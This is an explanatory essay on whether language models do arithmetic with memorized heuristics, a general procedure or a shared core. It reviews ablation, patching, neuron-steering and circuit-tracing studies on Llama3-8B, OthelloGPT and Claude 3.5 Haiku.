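# Is arithmetic in language models a bag of memorized heuristics?

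## The question and the competing accounts

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given "226 - 68 =", Meta's Llama3-8B outputs "158" in a single step, without written working. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which examines what trained networks compute internally, study such problems because a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. A person could have memorized the result or worked it out. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) examined four open models and argued that they do neither, but instead use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow numerical rules that no single procedure organizes. Later work has found small mechanisms that models use across many kinds of arithmetic problem, so the dispute is now about whether models rely only on narrow rules or combine them with something more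 general.

### From "226 - 68 =" to "158"

The model first cuts the text into tokens, the units it reads and writes. Llama3-8B has one token for every whole number from 0 to 1,000, so the problem consists of four tokens (226, the minus sign, 68, the equals sign) and the answer is a fifth. The digits of 226 never appear separately. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that this tokenization limits their conclusions, since people subtract digit by digit on paper, and a model with single-digit tokens might also work differently from Llama3-8B.

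At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads carry information between positions. In this problem, a few of them copy the operands and the operator to the position of the equals sign, where the model must produce the answer. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and then into probabilities. Llama3-8B has 32 layers, so it must produce 158 in at most 32 sequential steps, though each step can do many operations in parallel.

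Most of the argument concerns the neurons inside the MLP layers. Leaving out a constant term, the output of such a layer is a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, v_i$$

Here x is the vector the layer reads, m_i(x) is the activation of neuron i, and v_i is a fixed vector that the neuron adds in proportion to its activation. Each neuron thus pairs a pattern it detects with a vector it writes. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) called these the "key" and "value" and tested this interpretation on a 16-layer model of Wikipedia text. They drew 160 neurons at random, collected the 25 text beginnings that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. One neuron fired on text ending in "substitutes", and another fired on passages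 about television shows.

The written vectors were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the token that a neuron's vector promoted most matched the actual next word of the neuron's top example in at most 3.5% of cases, though the chance rate was only 0.0004%. How the vectors combine matters more for arithmetic. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction was a token that no single neuron ranked first. Neurons can therefore jointly produce an answer that none of them would produce alone.

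The word "memories" here does not imply memorization, because any MLP layer fits the formula, including one that carries out a perfect algorithm. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents knowledge retrieval as "one interpretation" of the layer, which seems appropriately cautious.

To find out which parts matter, researchers interfere with them. In activation patching they run a second problem, say "21 + 17 =", save one internal value from it, and insert that value into the run on "226 - 68 =". If 158 then becomes less likely and 38 more likely, the patched part carried information that the answer depends on. Ablation is cruder: it switches a part off by setting it to zero or to its average value. Faithfulness applies ablation to everything outside a chosen set of parts c, and measures how much performance remains:

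$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. M stands for the intact model and ∅ for the model with every part ablated. If NL is 0.4 with everything ablated, 0.94 with only the chosen parts intact and 1 for the full model, faithfulness is (0.94 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 0.9. Nikankin and colleagues use logits as a proxy for accuracy. They compute the averages used for ablation over arithmetic prompts, so the ablated parts still supply whatever all such prompts have in common, such as the fact that a number should come next.

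### Four accounts

The simplest account is that the model stores a table of answers. It would have memorized 226 − 68 = 158 during training and would recall it much as it recalls the capital of France. Because each answer is stored separately, this account predicts that the model will fail on problems absent from the training text, and that damage to its weights will remove individual answers while leaving answers to similar problems intact.

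A bag of heuristics replaces the entries with overlapping rules. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B that fires on subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. In the running problem, it raises the correct answer, 158, along with 30 wrong ones. If a second neuron raised numbers that end in 8 and a third raised numbers from 140 to 165, then 158 would get all three boosts, while 148, 168, 178 and the other numbers from 150 to 165 would get two each. The correct answer would rank highest even though no neuron had subtracted anything. If the model works this way, removing one rule should shrink the correct answer's lead on the problems that rule covers and leave most other problems unaffected. Wrong answers should often have the right last digit or roughly the right size.

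The third account is that the model runs one general procedure, such as subtraction with borrowing. For 226 − 68, this gives a ones digit of 16 − 8 = 8, a tens digit of 12 − 1 − 6 = 5, and a hundreds digit of 2 − 1 = 1. A network may use a different method, and one that reads 226 as a single token would have to recover the digits before using this one. But any general procedure should handle new operands about as well as familiar ones of the same difficulty, and damage to one step should cause errors on every problem that needs it.

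The fourth account, a shared core with a memorized tail, combines two recent findings. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. They identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of one layer's MLP, that take part in this problem, in plain sums, and in questions about weekdays and hours. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found that arithmetic gets worse when they remove parts of the weights that few inputs use. Both findings could hold for the same model if a small core of neurons does work common to many problems and a long tail of others corrects it for particular ranges, operators or phrasings. Damage to the core should then hurt many tasks at once, while damage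 to the tail should hurt only a few problems or a single format.

### 500,500 problems

Comparing the number of addition problems with the number of neurons bears on the first account. There are 500,500 addition problems in which both operands and the sum lie between 0 and 999, because each sum s has s + 1 ordered pairs of operands and these add up to 1,000 × 1,001 / 2. Nikankin and colleagues attribute most of the model's performance on an operator to about 3,200 neurons. That is roughly 156 addition problems per neuron, or 78 if a + b and b + a count as one problem. Even all the neurons in Llama3-8B would be too few for a table with one neuron per ordered problem. Since 200 neurons are about 1.5% of a layer, the 32 layers together have somewhat more than 400,000.

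With 3,200 neurons for 500,500 problems, each neuron must serve many problems. The network could still store a table of answers by spreading each entry over a combination of neurons. An answer below 1,000 takes about ten bits, so all 500,500 answers take about 5 million bits. Each neuron in Llama3-8B has three weight vectors of 4,096 numbers, so 3,200 neurons have about 39 million weights, which is enough raw capacity for such a table. The prevalence of neurons that fire on patterns such as "both operands are odd" or "the result lies between 150 and 180" is stronger evidence against a table than the neuron count, because an arbitrary code for stored answers would have no reason to produce them.

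### What "memorized" means

Much of the disagreement comes from one word with three uses.

In the first sense, memorizing means storing a training example. Merullo and colleagues test for this by giving a model 64 tokens of a passage from its training data and checking whether it reproduces the next 48 exactly. In arithmetic, this would mean storing the string "226 - 68 = 158".

The second use concerns rules learned by rote. The boundaries in a rule such as "results between 150 and 180" come from training, not from the nature of subtraction. The rule is stored in the weights as a fixed item, even though it applies to many problems that may never have appeared in the training text.

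The third account concerns how widely the model uses a given part of its weights. Merullo and colleagues measure loss curvature, which is how fast the model's error grows when its weights move in a given direction. Average curvature over a large sample of text is higher in directions the model uses for many inputs, and close to zero in directions that matter only to scattered inputs. On this scale, they place arithmetic and factual recall between verbatim recitation and logical reasoning, and suggest that both rely on specialized directions "regardless of whether those individual datapoints are memorized".

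Nikankin and colleagues deny memorization in the first sense and affirm it in the second. They write in the abstract that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization", but in the conclusion they describe the bag as "a combination of many memorized rules". They are using the word loosely, not contradicting themselves, but the two sentences give opposite impressions when quoted separately.

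The second sense also doesn't separate heuristics from algorithms. A child who adds in columns relies on a memorized table of one hundred single-digit sums, but the method is still fully general. The third sense could count even an exact, general subtraction mechanism as "memorized", because most text contains no arithmetic and the mechanism could sit in weights that few inputs use.

### Othello and the heuristics hypothesis

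The phrase "bag of heuristics" entered this debate through work on the board game Othello. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, jylin04 and colleagues (2024) studied an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters that predicts legal moves from the list of moves so far. Earlier work had shown that a linear classifier can read the board state from the network's internal vectors, but not how the network computes that state. The team conjectured that it aggregates many local rules instead of running "a crisp algorithm with a short description length".

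One such rule shifts the squares B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" whenever a move lands on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule is wrong in some positions, and later layers correct the error. For the next stage, deciding which moves are legal, the team found 610 neurons that matched groups of legal-move patterns almost perfectly across 60,000 positions. Ablating pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and barely changed the probabilities for other squares. In the last layer, ablation instead raised the probability by 15% on average, which suggests that the pattern neurons there suppress legal moves.

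The team could not rule out that the network had also learned a succinct algorithm. They also worried that the network was far larger than its task required, which left room for many rules that a smaller network could not hold. Nikankin and colleagues, who cite this as concurrent work, regard arithmetic as the more surprising case, because local rules might be enough to predict legal moves, but no simple heuristic is likely to cover all possible sums.

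A reader of the Othello report raised a harder problem, using an adder described in textbooks on circuit complexity. The adder has a small, fixed number of layers, and each gate performs a simple Boolean operation. Someone inspecting the gates one at a time would see many local checks and no algorithm, even though the circuit adds correctly. The circuit is an algorithm because a short rule generates all the gates, for inputs of any length. So neurons that look like heuristics could together be running a precise algorithm in parallel.

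*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* (Sodium, 2024), a LessWrong post, uses the same vocabulary to propose a much broader thesis, that heuristics are a good general model of what neural networks compute and that networks generalize by combining learned heuristics in new ways. With less confidence, Sodium also proposes that learning and combining enough heuristics would suffice for human-level AI and beyond. The post separately claims that the easiest way to reach a faithful, complete, minimal and comprehensible explanation of a network's computation is to decompose it into heuristics, perhaps a thousand to a million for one prediction.

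The hypothesis's weak point is its definition of a heuristic. Sodium counts any local, simple, interpretable function learned from training data, including any Boolean or arithmetic operation and any lookup. Almost any computation can be broken into such pieces, and Sodium concedes that with an unlimited bag the hypothesis fits everything. Sodium defends it by predicting that people will be able to understand the resulting decompositions, a claim that could turn out false. Commenters objected that simple parts do not guarantee this, since a computer is hard to understand even though each of its logic gates is easy to understand. One suggested limits that would give the hypothesis some content, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others below it. Sodium preferred to wait for more experiments.

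For arithmetic, I think the objection defeats the broad version. Sodium's definition would count both the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues describe and the steps of column subtraction as heuristics, so it cannot distinguish the four accounts. Nikankin and colleagues make a narrower claim. They specify types of numerical pattern and make predictions that could prove false about which problems the model will do worse on when they remove the matching neurons. Sodium also warns that, across the whole literature, researchers will find more simple rules than complicated structures whatever the truth is, because simple rules are easier to find.

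### Telling a shared core from a heap

If the same neurons handle plain sums, months and clock times, they do something more general than detect results between 150 and 180. If arithmetic were only a bag of heuristics, each task would have its own set. Overlap alone is weak evidence against this, because a neuron that makes every number token more likely would appear in all three tasks. A better test is to move an internal value from one task into another and predict the result in advance. If the tasks share an adder, inserting the value from "six months after August" (8 + 6) into an unrelated sum should make the model answer 14.

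Another test is to remove the tail of specialized parts and measure how accurate the model remains. A model with a core that works on its own should still get many problems right, or at least roughly right, while a heap of heuristics should lose problems in proportion to what is removed. Much depends on how the experimenter defines the tail. Weights that ordinary text seldom uses may be ones that every sum uses, and removing those would destroy the core too. A collapse in accuracy is also ambiguous, since a core might supply an approximate result that needs the tail to become exact.

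Training frequency is a third kind of evidence. If the model uses a table, its accuracy on a problem should follow how often that exact problem appeared in the training text. If it uses heuristics, accuracy should follow the frequency of the numbers and patterns involved, and if it has learned a general procedure, accuracy should depend little on either. A model with a core and a tail should have decent accuracy on rare problems and do better on common ones. Small numbers are both more frequent and easier to add, so a comparison is weak evidence about memorization unless it holds number size fixed.

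The last test is the length of the description, which the adder example illustrates. Describing 3,200 unrelated neurons takes 3,200 entries, each giving a pattern and the vector that goes with it. Suppose instead that a whole group of neurons followed one formula, each firing according to the remainder of the sum for some period. If they differed only in the period and in where the peak falls, two numbers per neuron would replace the separate entries. Othello shows why this test is not enough on its own. The 1,036 patterns that make a move legal all follow from one sentence about lines of the opponent's pieces, but a network may still have learned each pattern separately, in separate weights, with separate mistakes. A short description shows that the parts form a system, but the tests of reuse and removal are needed to tell whether the model shares one mechanism across problems or keeps many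 similar copies.

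## Switching off single neurons

The evidence for a bag of heuristics comes mainly from experiments that remove neurons. Nikankin and colleagues (ICLR 2025) located the layers and attention heads that arithmetic depends on, picked out the important neurons in those layers, and sorted them by the numerical patterns they fire on. Then they removed groups of neurons to see which problems the model got wrong.

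They studied Llama3-8B most closely and repeated the main experiments on Llama3-70B and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None of the four had extra training on arithmetic. With operands up to 300, Llama3-8B correctly answers 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions (ignoring remainders) and 84% of multiplications. Pythia-6.9B gets 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, and GPT-J gets 23% and 9%. Pythia-6.9B's and GPT-J's division scores of 75% and 64% overstate their skill, because half of the division problems have the answer 0.

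### Finding the layers that matter

Each prompt had the four-token form of "226 - 68 =", with no solved examples in front. For each operator, the team used 100 prompts to find the important parts of the model and another 100 to check them, and kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. They patched in values from a second problem, one attention head or MLP layer at a time, and scored the effect of each patch as

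$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{b_{\text{after}}}{b_{\text{before}}} + \frac{a_{\text{before}}}{a_{\text{after}}}\right) - 1$$

Here a is the probability of the right answer (158) and b is the probability of the answer to the second problem (38 for "21 + 17 ="), each before or after the patch. A patch that changes nothing scores 0. If a patch lowers the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises the probability of 38 from 0.001 to 0.004, the effect is (4 + 1.5)/2 − 1, or 1.75. Most of this score comes from the 0.003 rise in the probability of 38, because the measure counts relative changes. This could have distorted the ranking, but the team found the same components most important when it used logits instead of probabilities.

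Both the measure and the outline of the circuit come from Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023). *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* traced the same route in GPT-J and three other models. Attention carries the operands and the operator to the last token, where MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the result. To separate the operands from the result, Stolfo and colleagues swapped problems with equal answers, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. In GPT-J, the late MLP layers at the last token accounted for 40.2% of the effect of all MLP layers (on a logarithmic scale) when the answer changed, but only 4.4% when it stayed the same. These layers therefore mostly contribute information about the answer. In one of them, the researchers also ranked 4,096 output dimensions. Half of the top 400 for sums in digits were also among the top 400 for sums in number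 words. The overlap was 22% with copying a number from the text and about 10% with factual questions, the level expected by chance.

In Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues found that addition, subtraction and division need six attention heads each, and multiplication needs twenty. Three heads serve all four operators. One copies the first operand to the last position, one copies the operator, and one copies the second operand. When the team stopped these heads from passing on information that their source positions had received from earlier tokens, the circuit worked as well as before. So the operands reach the last position separately, and the model combines them only there. The first MLP layer prepares the numbers beforehand. One of its neurons fires for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8.

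With only these heads and the MLP layers intact, the circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 and was lowest for multiplication, at 0.90. Faithfulness compares logits, so an average of 0.96 does not mean that the circuit alone gets 96% of problems right. A wrong answer could still have a slightly higher logit than the right one on many problems.

To find where the answer appears, the team used a second method. For each layer and token position, they trained a linear classifier to read the answer, one of 1,000 numbers, from the model's internal vector. The classifiers succeeded only at the last position, from layer 16 on. Such classifiers can pick up information the model never uses, but these results agree with those from patching, which does test whether the model uses the information. Both methods point to the MLP layers in the second half of Llama3-8B.

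### From layers to neurons

The team next patched the neurons of these layers one by one. Very few had a large effect. Faithfulness was high even when the team kept only the top 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, about 1.5% of each layer, and set the rest to their averages. This gives 3,200 neurons per operator.

Nikankin and colleagues report that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator are unique, and therefore treat the neurons as four separate circuits. The 45% appears to come from an average overlap of 54% between the sets for two operators, where overlap is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of 3,200 neurons with that overlap have about 2,240 in common, or 70% of each set. If so, at most about 30% of an operator's neurons can be absent from all the other sets. Two random picks of 200 neurons per layer would share only about 1.5%.

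So the operators share most of their important neurons, which makes the four circuits look less separate than the 45% suggests. This does not refute the bag-of-heuristics hypothesis, because a neuron that fires when the first operand is small could help with both addition and subtraction, and a neuron can also serve different functions for different operators.

### Sorting neurons by rule

To see what a neuron responds to, the team plotted its activation for every pair of operands. Many plots showed stripes, bands or grids that a person could describe in a few words. The team used these patterns to define five types of heuristic by hand.

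| Type | Condition for firing | Example from Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | An addition neuron for results from 240 to 270, which most strongly promotes 254, 255 and 253 |
| Modulo | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | A multiplication neuron for multiples of 13, which promotes 585, 936 and 546 |
| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | An addition neuron for results with 6 in the tens place, which promotes 164, 163 and 464 |
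| Identical operands | Both operands are equal | A subtraction neuron that promotes 0 |
| Multi-result | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | A division neuron for the results 1, 2, 7 and 8 |

Nikankin and colleagues call a neuron a direct heuristic if its activation depends on both operands and the vector it writes promotes matching answers. All the examples in the table are direct, at least in part. An indirect heuristic depends on one operand and often writes information for later layers instead of an answer. For example, one neuron in layer 16 fires when the operands are small, but the numbers it promotes most are 922, 169 and 322, which have no obvious connection to small operands.

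The team then automated the matching. For example, one rule for subtraction is "the result lies between 150 and 180". With operands from 0 to 300 and no negative results, there are 45,451 problems, and 4,216 of them satisfy this rule. The procedure takes the 4,216 problems on which the neuron is most active and counts how many satisfy the rule. For a direct heuristic, it first multiplies each activation by the logit that the neuron's vector gives the correct answer, so that the neuron must both be active and promote the correct answer. If at least 60% of the selected problems satisfy the rule, the neuron counts as implementing it. A neuron can match several rules, and the team matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator to at least one.

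The team chose the threshold of 0.6 as a compromise between false matches and missed matches, after estimating the number of each by hand. The threshold is stricter for some rules than for others. Only 9% of subtraction problems have results between 150 and 180, so a neuron that fired at random would score about 9% on that rule, far below the threshold. But half of all problems have an even first operand, so a random neuron would score 50% on that rule, and one that fired somewhat more often for even numbers would pass.

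Ranking also hides the shape of a neuron's response. Suppose a neuron's activation falls as the first operand grows. The problems that activate it most have the smallest first operands, so it perfectly matches both "first operand from 0 to 50" and "first operand from 0 to 100", although its response has no boundary at 50 or 100. The 91% figure shows that most important neurons track simple properties of numbers, but it is weaker evidence that they implement rules with sharp cutoffs, which the word "heuristic" suggests.

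### Removing the matching neurons

If the rules matter, removing one should mainly reduce accuracy on the problems it covers. For each rule, Nikankin and colleagues took 100 problems that satisfy it and 100 that do not, and set all the neurons assigned to the rule to zero. For most rules, accuracy fell more on the problems that satisfied the rule. Accuracy on these problems fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%.

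The model thus still solved about two thirds of the problems after losing an entire rule. The team gives two reasons. Some neurons have low recall, meaning they stay inactive on many problems that satisfy their rule, so removing them has no effect on those problems. The model also uses several rules on each problem, so the remaining ones can still produce the right answer. Both explanations are consistent with the bag of heuristics, but low recall also means that the short label describes some neurons poorly.

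A second experiment chose which neurons to remove separately for each problem, based on the rules the problem satisfied. For example, "226 - 68 =" satisfies rules for an even first operand, a result between 150 and 180, and a result that ends in 8. For each problem, the team removed the neurons that best matched its rules, up to a fixed number, and compared this with removing the same number of neurons matched to rules it did not satisfy. Removing the neurons for satisfied rules lowered accuracy much more. The result was the same in the other three models, most clearly in Llama3-70B. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, both in the finished model and at earlier points in its training.

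These are the strongest results in the paper, because the team predicted which neurons matter for a given problem using only the labels, the operands and the correct answer. But the comparison group is fairly weak, because neurons from rules that a problem does not satisfy are often inactive on it, and setting an inactive neuron to zero has little effect however the model does arithmetic. A stronger test would remove neurons that are equally active on the problem but match no rule. If that did as much damage, the results would show only that active neurons matter, whatever their labels.

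### Why some answers are wrong

Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for Llama3-8B's errors. Too few heuristic neurons might apply to a problem, or enough might apply but each might contribute too little to the correct answer. To test these explanations, they compared 50 problems that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong.

The problems the model got wrong had more associated neurons on average, which counts against the idea that it fails because it has too few heuristics. The team then added up how much all the heuristic neurons raised the logit of the correct answer, based on how strongly each neuron fired and how strongly its vector promoted that answer. This total was slightly lower for the problems the model got wrong. They concluded that the model fails mainly because its heuristics promote the right answer too weakly.

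This finding is tentative because it rests on 100 problems and a slight difference. It also measures only the neurons' total support for the correct answer, not their support for other numbers, and a model answers wrongly when another number gets a higher logit. If a model answered 226 − 68 with 148, we would need to compare the neurons' support for 158 with their support for 148. Support for wrong numbers might even explain why failed problems match more rules, since each additional rule also promotes many wrong numbers.

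### Steering the answer

Breaking a model's arithmetic is easier than controlling it, so producing a chosen wrong answer is better evidence about what the neurons do. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for addition in Llama3-8B, with operands and sums up to 999. They selected the 320 neurons with the largest average patching effect anywhere in layers 16 to 31, roughly one in 700 of the neurons in those layers. Setting these to zero lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while setting 320 random neurons to zero left it at 92.1%. Keeping arithmetic working may still require ten times as many neurons.

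The team then looked for neurons that represent a single digit of the sum, such as a 6 in the ones place. When they applied the 0.6 matching rule to the ones, tens and hundreds digits, only 66 of the 320 neurons passed. This is consistent with the 91% that Nikankin and colleagues found, because their list of rules was much longer and included operands, ranges and remainders. The 320 neurons do carry each digit as a group, since a simple linear classifier given all their activations identified it with over 90% accuracy.

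Du and colleagues used the classifier's weights to rank the neurons for each digit. To change a sum that ends in 6 into one that ends in 7, they set the top 50 neurons for a final 6 to zero and the top 50 for a final 7 to their average activation on sums that end in 7. With 120 + 16, for example, the model then answers 137 instead of 136. Across all pairs of digits, this succeeded in 81.4% of cases for the ones place, 68.1% for the tens place, and only 39.0% for the hundreds place, even with 100 neurons for the hundreds. The ones-place rates were lower in other models, at 49.4% in Llama3.2-3B and 42.3% in Llama3-70B. Subtraction in Llama3-8B took 150 neurons to reach 61.4%.

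The success rates also depend on which digit replaces which. The final 0 of a sum could be changed to 1 in 98.6% of cases, to 2 in 95.2% and to 9 in 93.4%, but to 4 in only 29.9% and to 5 in 37.4%. If the ten digits are arranged in a circle, 0 and 9 are neighbours, although they are the furthest apart on a number line. Ten separately memorized rules, one for each last digit, would not explain this pattern. It makes more sense if the neurons respond in a graded way to a circular code for the last digit, and Du and colleagues suspect a connection with the periodic features that other researchers have found in number representations.

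Steering the ones digit also corrected 213 of the 388 test problems that the model had answered incorrectly. This supports the view that the model often fails only because the push toward the right answer is too weak. However, the experimenters had to supply the correct digit, so the result does not show that the model had already worked it out.

### How far the sample reaches

Nikankin and colleagues say their study is limited because people defined the categories. They looked at plots, described the patterns they recognized, and then searched for more of the same. The 9% of neurons without a label may follow patterns that nobody has thought of, and the team says these patterns might also be part of the bag of heuristics. The labels that were assigned may also miss a neuron's actual pattern. For example, one subtraction neuron is labelled "result divisible by 8", but the ten numbers it promotes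 most are all divisible by 16.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested how stable the same labels are across formats. They gave Llama-3 models the same calculations as equations, Python code and word problems, and classified the neurons that were important in all three. In Llama-3-8B, almost all of these neurons received some label in every format, at least for addition, subtraction and multiplication. But only 30.6% received the same families of rules in all three, with 53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication. Partial agreement was much higher, with the label sets for two formats overlapping by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a neuron's rule were simply "the result lies between 150 and 180", the wording of the problem should not change it. Either the neurons respond to more than their labels describe, or the matching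 procedure is sensitive to small changes in activation.

The choice of problems also limits the findings. Nikankin and colleagues searched for the circuit using only prompts that the model answered correctly, to reduce noise and isolate the parts that produce right answers. This excludes few problems for Llama3-8B, except in multiplication, because the model answers most problems correctly. Pythia-6.9B gets only 4% of subtraction problems right, so its subtraction circuit describes just those problems, which may be unusually easy. The selection also makes it hard to find neurons that mainly cause errors. Naganna and colleagues also selected their neurons using correct answers, so their study does not resolve this concern.

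All the numbers had to fit into one token, and most of the neuron experiments used operands no larger than 300. That range gives 90,601 addition problems (301 × 301), less than a fifth of the 500,500 whose operands and sum are below 1,000. The experiments also left out problems with negative answers. Du and colleagues extended part of the evidence to sums up to 999, but they also used only single-token numbers.

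### Would a general procedure look different?

Finding that the important neurons are narrow does not by itself show that the model has no algorithm. A model could subtract exactly, digit by digit, and then write out its answer with 30 neurons, ten for each place. For 226 − 68, three of them would fire, one for a 1 in the hundreds place, one for a 5 in the tens place and one for an 8 in the ones place. Each would promote every number with that digit in that place, and only 158 would be promoted by all three.

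The matching procedure would give each of these neurons a perfect score as a digit-pattern heuristic. Removing the neuron for a final 8 would cause errors only on problems whose answers end in 8. Removing the three neurons that match a problem would make its answer wrong, while removing three that do not match would not affect it. An exact general procedure would therefore pass both ablation tests, because they show only that narrow neurons write the answer, and any procedure needs some way to write its answer.

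Llama3-8B differs from this imaginary model in other ways. It uses thousands of neurons instead of 30, and many of them follow rules that digit-by-digit subtraction doesn't need, such as divisibility by 13 or results between 240 and 270. It also gets 16% of multiplications wrong. Nikankin and colleagues contrast such errors with the robustness of a true algorithm. The errors do count against an exact procedure, but they count less against a general procedure that the network carries out imprecisely. A procedure could also estimate the size of the answer and combine this estimate with the answer's remainders for several periods, in which case we would expect range and modulo neurons at its output.

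Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose a reconciliation along these lines in *Modular Arithmetic*. They argue that language models process the ones, tens and hundreds digits in separate circuits. In a small exploratory check of individual neurons in those circuits, they found that many of the most informative neurons showed the kinds of pattern that Nikankin and colleagues describe. For example, one neuron in the circuit for the ones digit responded to whether the result was even. They suggest that heuristic neurons may approximate small digit-level routines, which would make them a sign of structured processing instead of an alternative to it. They call the results preliminary, and they examined too few neurons to show how common such cases are.

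The claim that the heuristics combine in no particular order also needs qualification. Indirect heuristics write information that later layers use, so some neurons have to act before others. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, tracked predictions through GPT-NeoX-20B, a 44-layer open model, by converting its internal vector into a word prediction after every attention and MLP module. For sums of small numbers, the correct answer began to appear around layer 26 and became the top prediction around layers 32 to 34. For larger numbers, it appeared around layers 35 to 40 and became the top prediction only in the last layer. By layer 28, the top-ranked numbers after the attention module were already about the right size. An approximate answer that later layers refine would fit a multi-step procedure, but it would also fit votes that accumulate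 across layers, with the range neurons happening to act early.

Baeumel and colleagues go further and describe the model's method as function-like, with one operand as the argument and the other gradually turning into the result. They base this on the finding that in 64% of additions, only one of the two operands appeared as a top prediction after an attention module. But an operand can be present in the vector without being readable as a word, and they accept that their method would miss it. In Llama3-8B, separate heads deliver both operands to the last position. Baeumel and colleagues also swapped attention outputs between prompts that differed in one operand or in the operator, and the probability of the right answer fell sharply in some layers. This confirms that attention delivers the inputs, but it does not test the bag of heuristics, because they did not intervene on any neurons. They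 leave it to future work to show that the MLP layers depend on what attention delivers.

The largest gap in the neuron evidence is that switching off heuristic neurons does not show how their inputs are computed. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 should respond to 226 − 68 and to 300 − 142, but not to 226 − 168. Because 226 − 68 and 226 − 168 share the same first operand, the neuron's input must already depend on both numbers. If earlier layers record the size of each operand along a fixed direction, the neuron's input weights could subtract one from the other in a single step. Size is not enough for a rule such as "the result ends in 8", because 158 and 159 are almost equal. The model needs the last digits of both operands and some way of combining them. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in the first layer that mark numbers ending in 8, and they propose that later neurons build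 on such features. Switching off the heuristic neurons cannot show how the model combines the 6 of 226 and the 8 of 68 to get the 8 of 158.

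## Tracing an addition inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Before a neuron can promote numbers that end in 8, the model has to work out that the answer ends in 8. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces this earlier step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The paper's example is "calc: 36+59=". Haiku answers 95, and it also gets every other sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 right. It estimates the size of the sum, works out the last digit separately, and combines the two. The researchers did not find a memorized table of sums or the longhand method taught in school, the two explanations one might expect according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

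### A substitute model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of Haiku's MLP layers using 30 million units called features. Like a neuron, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and fires to some degree, but it can contribute to the output of every later MLP layer as well as its own. The training penalizes the transcoder for using many features at once, which favours features with a specific meaning. On average, only 235 are active at each token.

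Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a substitute model that is easier to interpret but not an exact copy. The transcoder's normalized reconstruction error for Haiku is 21.7%. For a smaller 18-layer research model, the best substitute chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of fairly difficult test texts. To study a single prompt, the researchers add back the part of each layer's output that the transcoder misses, as a fixed correction, and hold the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The corrected substitute then gives exactly Haiku's output on that prompt, but it may compute that output through different steps.

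The next stage is a graph of which features drive which. Because attention is fixed, the direct effect of a feature s on a later feature t is one number:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here a_s is the activation of the first feature and w is a weight that stays fixed for the prompt. The sum of all the effects on a feature determines whether it fires. A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers keep the features that contribute most to the answer and group similar ones by hand. They also leave out features that only detect that the text is arithmetic or promote numbers in general. Those features are necessary for the answer, but they do not explain why the model answers 95 instead of 94.

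Finally, the researchers test the graph on Haiku itself. They typically reverse the contribution of a group of features by setting it to the negative of its original value, then measure what happens to later features and to the answer. Some of these checks are almost guaranteed to succeed, because fixed weights determine the direct effect of one feature on the next. Changes in the model's answer are much better evidence, and Lindsey and colleagues give them the most weight.

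### Two paths to 95

To label the arithmetic features, the team recorded how strongly each one fired at the equals sign on all 10,000 problems and plotted the results on a 100 × 100 grid. A feature for one operand appears as a stripe, a feature for a particular sum as a diagonal line, and a feature for a pair of last digits as a lattice of evenly spaced points. Nikankin and colleagues had plotted neurons in the same way.

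On the first path, features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates features for "the sum is near 92". On the second path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a lookup feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for "the sum ends in 5". Near the end of the network, the two paths together activate features for sums that end in 95, and the model outputs 95.

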